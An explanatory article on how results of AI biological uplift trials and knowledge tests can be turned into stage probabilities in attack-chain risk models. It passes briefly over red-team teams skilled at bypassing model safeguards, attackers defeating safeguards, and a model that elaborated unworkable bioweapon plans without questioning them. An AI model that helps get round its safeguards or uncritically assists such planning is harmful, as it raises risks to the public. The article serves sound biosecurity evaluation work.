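# From Biological Uplift Studies to Probabilities in Risk Models

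## How attack-chain models use probabilities, and what uplift changes

Biological uplift studies test whether access to an AI system, usually a large language model, helps people plan or carry out biological work that an attacker could misuse. Uplift is the change in people's performance that this access causes. The most direct design is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some participants an AI system, leave the rest (the control group) with existing tools, usually the internet, and compare the two groups' performance.

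Unlike uplift studies, risk models come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases. To model a biological attack this way, a modeller splits it into stages, assigns each stage a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a yearly figure.

AI developers run uplift studies partly to decide what safeguards a system needs before release, but a trial result alone is not enough to make that decision. Righetti (2025) poses the remaining question in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*: if researchers find that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to make a virus in the laboratory, how much more likely does a major epidemic become? More generally, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of people who complete a task can make an attack eleven times as likely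 or barely change its probability, depending on quantities that the trial did not measure.

### The attack chain and its formula

An attack chain is the sequence of stages that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm. Each stage has a stage probability, the chance that an actor completes it, given success at the stages before. The formula is

expected attacks per year = N × r × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

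where N is the number of actors who might attempt an attack, r is the number of attempts each makes in a year (usually far below one), and p₁ to pₖ are the stage probabilities. While the result is small it is practically the same as the chance of at least one attack in a year. If attacks occur independently, 0.04 expected attacks correspond to a probability of 3.9%. The two part company only at higher values, since one expected attack a year still means a 37% chance of a year without any. Multiplying by the harm per attack turns the figure into expected deaths or damage.

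Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the general form of such models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it for the organisation SaferAI and tested it on cyber attacks, but they mean it to cover biological weapons too. They estimate the factors first for actors who make little or no use of AI and then for actors who have it. The difference between the two totals is the risk that AI adds. They estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts because AI could raise the first by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried, and the second by speeding up those who would have tried anyway.

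Modellers have to judge how finely to divide the chain. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match to a test than broad ones. But each division commits the modeller to a particular route, and Murray and colleagues warn that experts estimating narrow stages may each picture a different mechanism, so that the product of their estimates doesn't describe a coherent attack. They also leave out a stage if an earlier one already covers the ways it could fail, because otherwise the model would count the same obstacle twice.

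*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) used a simple chain model of biological risk to ask whether the many poorly resourced actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater danger. In the model, an actor has to pass N independent steps between intent and event (N is the number of steps here, not the number of actors as in the formula above). The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event occurs, the perpetrator is still likely to be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the chance of success most.

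Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand weak actors each pass any step with probability 0.1, and one strong actor passes any step with probability 0.9. Over five steps, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.01 for the weak actors combined and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for the strong actor. Over two steps, the figures are 10 and 0.81. An AI system that made one step trivial for everyone would in effect shorten the chain by one step, which would multiply the weak actors' expected successes by ten but the strong actor's by only about 1.1.

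*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) adds AI to the chain by writing every scenario twice, once without AI and once with it, and comparing the probability and consequence of the two versions. AI raises the risk if either the probability or the consequence goes up, unless the other falls by more. The first version, from January 2024, has six steps: insight (the intent to do harm forms), idea (a plan takes shape), sequence (biological data), biosystem (making the physical pathogen), testing, and dispersal. The June 2024 revision has five. Walsh used the same steps with and without AI because AI tools could not then reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. A modeller today would have to check that assumption again.

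The January version also gives rough ratings of how likely an unskilled actor is to complete each step: high for insight, idea and sequence, low for making and testing the pathogen, and medium for dispersal. Walsh made these ratings by personal judgement and calls them notional. Walsh concludes from them that understanding AI's effect on the later steps may matter more than understanding its effect on the earlier ones, where the ratings are already high and leave little room for improvement.

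### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. If 1% of the control group and 11% of the AI group complete a task, absolute uplift is 10 points and relative uplift is 11. If the rates are 50% and 60%, absolute uplift is still 10 points, but relative uplift is only 1.2.

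In a chain, the ratio is what carries through to the total. Suppose that AI access raises one stage probability from p to p′ and changes nothing else. The number of actors, the rate of attempts and all the other stages then appear in both the old total and the new one, and they cancel:

new total ÷ old total = p′ ÷ p

The table gives an example of this for a five-stage chain and 1,000 actors who each make 0.01 attempts a year, or ten attempts a year in total. The values are arbitrary and are not estimates of real quantities.

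| | Without AI | 10 points added at stage C | 10 points added at stage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stage B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Stage C | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Stage D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stage E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Whole chain | 0.0004 | 0.0044 | 0.00048 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.0048 |
| Average interval | 250 years | 23 years | 208 years |

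Raising the probability of success at the hardest stage by ten percentage points increases the rate of attacks from one every 250 years to one every 23 years. The same increase at the stage that half of all attempts already pass raises the rate only to one every 208 years. The first change adds fifty times as many attacks per year as the second.

Absolute uplift also matters, because the number of extra attacks is N × r × (the other stage probabilities) × (p′ − p), which depends on the uplifted stage's starting value only through the difference. If stage C had started at 0.50 and risen to 0.60, with the other stages as in the table, AI would have added 0.04 attacks a year, as many as it adds by raising the stage from 0.01 to 0.11. The ratio would have been only 1.2 because the risk without AI would already have been much higher, at 0.2 attacks a year. An official who trusts an existing estimate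 of the total risk can simply multiply it by the ratio, but one without such an estimate needs the difference and the values for the rest of the chain.

No stage probability can exceed 1, so relative uplift at a stage with baseline probability p cannot exceed 1 ÷ p. Help at a stage that already succeeds 80% of the time can raise the total by at most a quarter. To save labour, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift in their cyber models for probabilities whose baseline is above 85%, where the largest possible factor is about 1.18. Equal gains at a stage also raise the total by smaller and smaller factors, because each starts from a higher probability. After the first ten points at stage C, another ten (from 0.11 to 0.21) would not quite double the total.

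### Four inferences from a trial to a risk

These calculations assume that p and p′ are known, but a modeller starts with a trial result. Getting from that result to a change in risk takes four inferences: from the observed success rates to a causal effect within the trial, from the trial's participants to real actors, from the trial's task to the stage, and from the stage to the total risk. Skipping one of these inferences amounts to assuming that the result carries over unchanged at that step.

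#### From observed rates to a causal effect

Suppose that 5 of 50 participants complete the task without AI, and 10 of 50 complete it with AI. The observed uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. In groups this small, chance alone could produce the difference. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower with AI to about 24 points higher, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. A modeller who enters only the ratio of 2 leaves this uncertainty out of the model.

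Ratios are least reliable for hard tasks, yet they matter most at the hard stages of an attack chain. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. If only one control participant succeeds, a second success in that group would have halved the ratio. Random assignment guards against systematic differences between the groups at the start, but not against control participants secretly using an AI system or more people dropping out of one group than the other.

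#### From participants to real actors

Participants are volunteers who work on a researcher's schedule. A real actor may have more or less time or money, and may start from a quite different level of skill. This difference in starting skill makes it unclear which measure of uplift the modeller should carry over from the study to the risk model.

Suppose novices in a trial succeed 1% of the time without AI and 11% with it. Multiplying by eleven fails for experts who succeed 20% of the time unaided, since it would give 220%. Adding ten percentage points fails for people less skilled than the participants. If their unaided rate is 0.1%, it would rise about a hundredfold, to 10.1%, and they would almost match the novices, who started out ten times as successful.

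The S-shaped curve in Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests a compromise. If AI help works like additional power, it moves every actor the same distance along the curve. If the curve is logistic, this multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant. Going from 1% to 11% multiplies the odds by about 12. The same factor raises 0.1% to about 1.2%, which seems reasonable, and 20% to about 75%, which seems too much because people who already know the material have less to learn. Righetti's six-parameter model of attacks by individuals avoids the choice by using a separate pair of rates for each group, and the rate for the most skilled group only doubles, from about 20% to about 40%. Only trials with participants at several skill levels could settle how uplift varies with skill.

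Real actors will probably also use a different AI system from the one in the trial. Murray and colleagues count uplift studies among the most comprehensive forms of evidence, but note that they are expensive and that their results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date. Their own risk models therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on each new system.

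#### From the task to the stage

A trial's outcome is almost always a proxy, a result that is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome of interest. When the proxy is a score, it can differ widely from the probability of success, so a written plan that earns 6 points out of 10 does not have a 60% chance of working. For example, a plan with nine sound parts and one fatal flaw may earn 9 points but fail every time.

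Even a task with a clear pass or fail result may cover only part of a stage. Suppose a stage has two independent requirements, and the trial tests only the first, which 1% of participants meet without AI and 11% meet with it. If actors meet the second 5% of the time with or without AI, the stage probability rises from 0.05% to 0.55%. Relative uplift is still 11, but absolute uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 0.5, which is a good argument for carrying over the ratio rather than the difference.

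Repeated attempts change the ratio, though. A trial participant typically has one try within a fixed period, while a real actor may have many. With ten independent tries, a 1% chance per try becomes 9.6% and an 11% chance becomes 69%. Relative uplift falls from 11 to about 7, and absolute uplift grows from 10 percentage points to 59. A modeller therefore has to define what counts as one attempt at each stage before entering any number from a trial, and check that the rate r does not count the same retries again.

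#### From the stage to the total risk

The rule that the total rises by a factor of p′ ÷ p holds only if everything else in the formula stays the same. AI may also change the number of people who try. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider this when estimating the numbers of actors and attempts, but they acknowledge that their models don't link the number of actors to the chance of success, although one would expect more people to try something that has become more likely to work. If an elevenfold rise in the chance of success at one stage also doubled the number of attempts, the total would rise by a factor of 22. The chances of success at later stages may change too, since people who got through a stage only because of AI may do worse afterwards than those who got through unaided.

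Uplift at a bottleneck stage raises the overall chance of success less when actors have another route that avoids that stage. Murray and colleagues combine alternative routes by multiplying their chances of failure and subtracting the product from one. Suppose each attempt includes both the chain in the table and a second route that avoids stage C and succeeds 2% of the time. Without AI, the chance that at least one route works is about 2.04%. After the elevenfold rise at stage C, it is about 2.43%, an increase of about a fifth.

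The size of the harm can change too. Walsh notes that probability and consequence are not independent, because a choice that would make an attack more severe may make an earlier step harder, and more severe disease may provoke a stronger public health response. Analysts therefore often hold one of the two fixed to keep comparisons simple.

#### A conversion that makes all four at once

Walsh makes all of these inferences in a small calculation in the revised paper. It uses a trial that the AI company OpenAI published in 2024, in which 100 participants answered five written tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Each task corresponded roughly to one of Walsh's five steps, and biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh used the scores in place of stage probabilities and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value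 for each step at random from the distribution of scores, multiplying the five values, and repeating this 10,000 times. The average probability for the whole chain was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. At a notional 100,000 deaths per attack, that is 500 expected deaths per scenario without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

A 3.4-fold increase in risk, spread evenly over five steps, is an increase of about 1.28 times at each step, or a rise in the average score from roughly 3.5 to 4.4 out of 10. Walsh says the trial showed no statistical difference between the groups, so these differences could have been noise. Multiplying across the steps still turned them into more than a tripling of risk, as it would have done with real differences.

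The other inferences are no better supported. Walsh applies the participants' results to attackers without adjustment, and uses scores for plans as probabilities of success while acknowledging that developing a plan is different from executing it. Walsh also assumes that the harm is the same in both scenarios and leaves out the number of attempts. Walsh describes both scenarios as theoretical and concedes that the number of assumptions may limit the framework's use for quantitative assessment. The 1,200 additional deaths are best read as an illustration of how the formula's result changes when the probability at every stage changes slightly.

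## Trials that score written attack plans

The OpenAI trial whose results Walsh converted into a risk estimate belongs to a group of studies in which participants write an attack plan, or answer questions about parts of one, and experts grade the text. These trials don't require a laboratory or dangerous materials, so researchers could run them early and AI developers still do. Their results are hard to use in a risk model because they are scores rather than probabilities.

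### The RAND and OpenAI studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, report a red-team study, in which participants play attackers and experts judge their plans. They ran it at the research institute RAND with language models available in summer 2023. The main comparison used twelve of the fifteen three-person teams. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labeled LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

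Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts scored its operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then calculated a viability score, the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). A plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other therefore scores lower than one that is middling in both.

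The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points and the teams with a language model 3.30, a difference of 0.22. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower with a model to about 0.8 points higher. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22. None of the plans reached 7, the lowest score in the "satisfactory" band.

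A team's make-up seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with a language model, to one scenario. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Based on the chat logs and interviews, its score seems to have come from careful reading of the scientific literature and hardly at all from the model. However, only four experts graded its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

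Walsh used the trial from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and participants spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each of the five tasks.

Accuracy scores measured whether an answer contained all the key steps. Access to GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness scores, which measured whether the answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI argues that significance is a poor test when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI also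 warns that the completeness scores may partly reflect how much people write down. Language models produce long, detailed answers, while someone who finds a detail on a website may not bother to record it.

### Models that refuse to answer

In the RAND study, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it complained of this afterwards. They went back to ordinary searches, so the study was partly comparing teams that all relied on the internet. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and its users had to check its answers. The difference of 0.22 points therefore applies to two products with their 2023 safeguards in place, and it gives little information about what the underlying models could have contributed without those safeguards.

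OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but gave the students the standard version. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. Since the groups differed in both training and model, the trial cannot show whether the experts' larger gain from AI (0.88, against 0.25 for the students) was due to their training or the model they used.

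Researchers should test the version of a model that matches the risk the modeller wants to estimate. A test without safeguards suits a stolen model, or one that anybody can download and modify. If people can reach the model only through a company's own service, the modeller also needs the probability that an attacker gets round the safeguards. Suppose 2% of people write a workable plan without AI and 10% do so with an unrestricted model. If a quarter of attackers defeat the safeguards and the rest gain nothing, the overall rate is 4%, and relative uplift falls from 5 to 2. A trial of the safeguarded product would measure this lower uplift directly, but the result would stop applying as soon as somebody published a reliable way round the safeguards.

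### Anthropic's trials of 2025 and 2026

The AI company Anthropic removed the safeguards for its own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had the company's model Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition.

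Anthropic used the result to help decide which safeguards the model needed and did not convert it into a probability of attack. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) presents the acquisition trials alongside expert red-teaming and tests of the models working alone. From this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to need stricter safeguards, so it released the model under the stricter set, which it calls ASL-3. A threshold rule like this requires only a judgement about whether the model is above or below the threshold.

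Anthropic reported two more trials in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The task was difficult, but scientists had already published methods for it. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", points at which a single error would make the procedure fail.

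The twelve participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten participants with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than those of six participants who had only the internet. The best had two critical failures, all but two had at least four, and nobody wrote a complete protocol. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone and averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists did not visibly improve on what the model wrote without them.

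In the second trial, ten biologists of similar background used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic describes no control group, so this was not an uplift trial in the usual sense. External experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan could work. To call the capability notable, Anthropic required at least one plan that had benefited substantially from the model and that someone could credibly carry out, but the experts found none. They also saw the model elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

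This criterion is more useful for a risk model than an average, because one workable plan among ten would matter even if the other nine were hopeless, and an average could hide it. With only ten participants, though, finding no workable plan is weak evidence that such plans are rare. If one person in ten could produce a workable plan, a group of ten would still include no such person about 35% of the time.

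Anthropic's later judgements are less reassuring. Its policy distinguishes two capabilities. The first is helping people with basic technical training with known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is enabling experts to develop new and far worse ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having the first capability. It judged that the model did not have the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it classified Mythos 5.1 the same way for both capabilities, again with some uncertainty.

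### From a plan score to a probability

The levels of RAND's scale describe a plan's flaws and have no success rates attached. There is also no reason to think that a rise from 3 to 4 adds as much to the chance of success as a rise from 6 to 7, because a plan at 4 may be just as certain to fail as a plan at 3.

A better approach is to choose a threshold score above which plans count as workable, then ask how AI changes the share of plans above it. This share can change far more, proportionally, than the average score. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, both close to the values in the RAND study. A threshold of 7 is then 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.02% of plans exceed it. If AI raises the mean by one point, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.6% of plans exceed it.

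The mean score has risen by a factor of 1.3 and the share of workable plans by a factor of 27. A modeller who used the average score as a probability, as Walsh did, would enter the factor of 1.3. But the factor of 27 is only as reliable as the assumed spread of scores, and the table shows how it changes with that spread for the same one-point rise.

| Standard deviation | Share above 7 when the mean is 3.5 | Share above 7 when the mean is 4.5 | Relative uplift |
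|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00003% | 0.018% | about 620 |
| 1.0 | 0.023% | 0.62% | 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.98% | 4.8% | 4.9 |
| 2.0 | 4.0% | 10.6% | 2.6 |

Absolute uplift moves in the opposite direction, rising from less than 0.02 percentage points in the first row to 6.6 in the last. The ratio also depends on the threshold. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 11 at a threshold of 6 and about 68 at a threshold of 8.

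All of these figures are calculated as if AI raised every score by the same amount. It might instead help the weakest participants most, which would narrow the spread of scores. If the mean rose from 3.5 to 4.5 while the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.7, the average plan would be better, but the share of workable plans, those scoring above 7, would drop slightly from 0.023% to 0.018%.

Estimating the spread of scores from a small trial can produce misleading probabilities, as the RAND results show. The standard deviation was about 0.6 among the four internet-only plans and about 1.0 among the eight plans written with a language model. Under bell curves fitted to these scores, roughly one in a billion plans written without a language model would score above 7, compared with one in ten thousand written with one. The teams with a language model had the lower average score, yet they would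 appear tens of thousands of times as likely to write a satisfactory plan. This ratio is too unreliable to use in a risk model because it depends entirely on the far ends of curves fitted to a handful of plans.

Counting the people who pass a threshold avoids the need to assume a bell curve. OpenAI did this with a threshold of 8 out of 10 and found that more participants reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the differences were again not statistically significant. In principle, only a 10 meant the answer would work. But very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, which concerned ideas, so OpenAI could learn nothing useful at those levels. Demanding thresholds generally cause this problem. If the true share above one is 0.6%, researchers would need about 160 participants to expect even one success. A lower threshold gives more successes to count but includes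 plans that would fail.

### Fatal errors

A total score also doesn't show how a plan's faults are distributed. RAND's geometric mean penalises unevenness, but not enough. A plan that scores 1 for biology cannot work, but if it scores 9 for operations, its viability score is 3, the same as a plan that scores 3 for both. One team with LLM A came fairly close to this pattern, scoring 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, or 2.37 overall.

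OpenAI dealt with the problem within each task by giving no points for advanced steps if the answer missed a basic step they depended on. But OpenAI also based each task on a different biological agent and process, a sensible precaution to keep participants from combining their answers into a usable plan. As a result, the five scores do not describe stages of the same attack, and Walsh's product of the five is open to the objection that Murray and colleagues raise against chains whose stages come from different imagined routes.

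Anthropic's gates record fatal errors separately from points, because a plan can score well and still contain fatal errors. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 of the maximum for a control group to 0.68 for runs in which the model worked alone. The model-only runs still contained three to five critical failures each. A modeller who entered 0.68 as a probability of success would be assigning a 68% chance to protocols that could not have worked as written.

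The number of critical failures is easier to convert into a rough probability. An average of 4.3 failures over 18 gates is a failure rate of 24% per gate. If failures at different gates were independent, the chance of passing all 18 would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. The average of 6.6 with Opus 4.6 would give about 0.03%, so cutting the number of failures by a third would make a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be 15%.

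The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful. Someone who misunderstands one part of a procedure will probably make related mistakes elsewhere, and a skilled participant may avoid most of them. If failures cluster this way, the same average could occur with many more flawless protocols than the calculation gives. The trial was too small to show whether this happened.

A fatal error in a document also does not mean that a real attempt would fail. People carrying out a plan can notice that a step has not worked, find out why and try again, so the success rate of written plans may underestimate a determined group's chance of success. It may also overestimate that chance, because a correct protocol still needs someone who can perform it. Anthropic says that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even after a perfect score. There is no reason to expect the two errors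 to cancel.

### How far graders agree

RAND's graders first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss them and scored them again. In the discussions, the experts who had given the lowest and highest scores spoke first. Mouton and colleagues report that the experts agreed on most plans from the start and changed their scores only modestly. But the discussion and rescoring lowered the plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average, over twice the difference between the teams with and without a model.

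If discussion lowers every score equally, the difference between the groups stays the same, but the share of plans above a fixed threshold falls. In the example with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, marking every plan half a point lower cuts the share above 7 from 0.023% to about 0.003%. A slightly stricter panel of experts could therefore lower a modeller's baseline by a factor of about seven while ranking the plans in the same order.

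OpenAI did not tell its graders which answers came from people with GPT-4. One specialist scored each answer, a second confirmed the score, and a language model checked it. Blinding protects the comparison between groups from grader bias, but confirming a score reveals less about how much graders disagree than a second independent score would. In the Mythos Preview scenario trial, several external experts graded the plans independently.

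Asking participants whether the AI helped is not a good substitute for grading their plans. One RAND team with LLM B said it had got the information it needed from the model, but received the lowest viability score of the twelve main teams. In separate red-teaming of Mythos Preview, several experts reported that the model helped most in the subjects they knew least. One pointed out that people also have the most trouble recognising errors in those subjects.

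### Criticism of the methods and later changes

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early research and found it often speculative, or limited in the maturity and transparency of its methods. The paper compared four studies of language models. The earliest had at most twelve participants and no internet-only group. Another, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants. The other two were the RAND and OpenAI studies. One firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four. A few months earlier, in a March 2024 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh had similarly called the RAND and OpenAI studies less useful as definitive findings than as opportunities to improve later research.

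Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Their own criticism weakens this conclusion, because small studies that could detect only large effects cannot rule out smaller ones. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 has since superseded it for the most capable models.

Later trials answered some of the criticism, but they used smaller groups. Anthropic tested models without safeguards, gave participants much more time than OpenAI had, recorded fatal errors in the plans, and published what results it would have considered notable.

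| Trial | With AI | Without AI | Working time | Safeguards on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, main comparison | 8 teams | 4 teams | Up to 80 hours per person | Yes |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people | 25 people | Up to 5 hours | No |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people | 25 people | Up to 5 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic 2025, acquisition plan | 8–10 people | 8–10 people | Up to 2 days | No |
| Anthropic 2026, virus protocol with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 6 people | 16 hours | No |
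| Anthropic 2026, catastrophic scenario | 10 people | None described | Up to 16 hours | No |

Comparisons between models are also difficult. In an earlier trial of the virus protocol task, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than participants with the newer Opus 4.6 in a later trial. The first group had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, and the second had three. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, or to the schedule, so it doesn't establish that the newer model was less helpful.

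Several of these trials drew graders from the same small circle. Two of RAND's eight experts were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, whose staff also designed OpenAI's tasks and scored the answers. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and graded Anthropic's acquisition trial the following year. This overlap may simply reflect how few people have the necessary expertise. But if these graders share a mistaken view of what makes a plan workable, repeating the trial with the same graders will not expose the mistake.

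*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published after Anthropic released that model in September 2026, agrees that the model probably does not give the help with new weapons that Anthropic's higher threshold describes. It objects that the judgement depends heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological assessment before release, although Anthropic had done so for other risks.

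### Planning an acquisition and carrying it out

Peppin and colleagues object more broadly that access to information is only one step toward an attack, and that no study they knew of had connected it to the later steps. This objection applies especially to acquisition, the subject of Anthropic's 2025 trial and one of OpenAI's five tasks. Participants wrote down how someone might obtain what an attack requires, but they did not approach a supplier, spend money or risk attracting attention. Evidence on those obstacles has to come from other kinds of research.

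A risk model should therefore treat the quality of the plan and success in carrying it out as separate quantities. Suppose AI raises the share of people with an adequate acquisition plan from 10% to 25%, and 4% of people with such a plan obtain the materials. If nobody can succeed without an adequate plan, the share of people who obtain the materials rises from 0.4% to 1%, which is the same relative uplift of 2.5. This holds for any stage with two independent requirements.

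Now suppose that 2% of people with an inadequate plan also succeed, because they correct their mistakes as they go. The stage probability rises only from 2.2% to 2.5%, a relative uplift of about 1.14. To choose between a relative uplift of 2.5 and one of 1.14, a modeller has to know how often people succeed despite a poor plan. A planning trial cannot measure this, because none of its participants tries to acquire anything.

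## Knowledge tests and expert mappings from scores to probabilities

A planning trial needs new participants and graders for every AI system it covers. Knowledge tests are much cheaper, because researchers can give each new model the same questions and mark its answers against a key. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. It looks more like a stage probability than a grader's points do, but someone still has to work out what it implies for an attacker's chance of success.

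### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers problems in virus research. For each question, the test-taker reads a description of an experiment, often with an image, and must work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find online. The large AI companies share the test through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it the closest thing to a common standard.

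Each question on the test comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the respondent has to identify all the correct ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Experts averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except language models and colleagues. The best reasoning model in the test's original 2025 study did better than 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice the experts' average.

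Models do not beat experts on every test of this kind. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. This result and the earlier one come from different models, but both tests concern troubleshooting. A claim that AI has passed "expert level" in biology therefore means little without the name of the test.

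### A trial of novices on eight tests

Zhang and colleagues used the Virology Capabilities Test and seven other tests to measure how much language models help novices. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program but had little experience of biology, did the coding and design tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

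Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They did better than the control group on seven of the eight tests. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5.1% for the control group, and 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens, against 10.4%.

The figure of 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds. Zhang and colleagues call its interval an odds-ratio interval. They also give adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a relative uplift of about 3.4. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported 17%. The distinction between a ratio of odds and a ratio of accuracies matters little at such low rates, but a great deal for groups with a higher starting rate.

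Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. The exception was a test of basic molecular biology techniques, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The novices had more time than the experts, up to 90 minutes for a question on which an expert had at most 30.

Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as those novices. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models did better, so novices probably lost some points by overruling correct answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1%. A few participants had found that exam's questions online, however, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

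A modeller therefore has two candidate scores for a novice with AI. The trial score applies to people who combine a model's answers with their own judgement, and the model's own score applies to someone who copies its answers. The model's own score is likely to become more relevant as people learn when to trust the models.

The only test without uplift was a long virology design task. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the central scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tests came from finding relevant information, and an actor who already has the right literature would gain less from a model. This result is less reliable than the others because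 the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Participants in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. Someone who acts on a wrong answer in a laboratory may lose time and materials before discovering the mistake, whereas on a test they would lose one mark.

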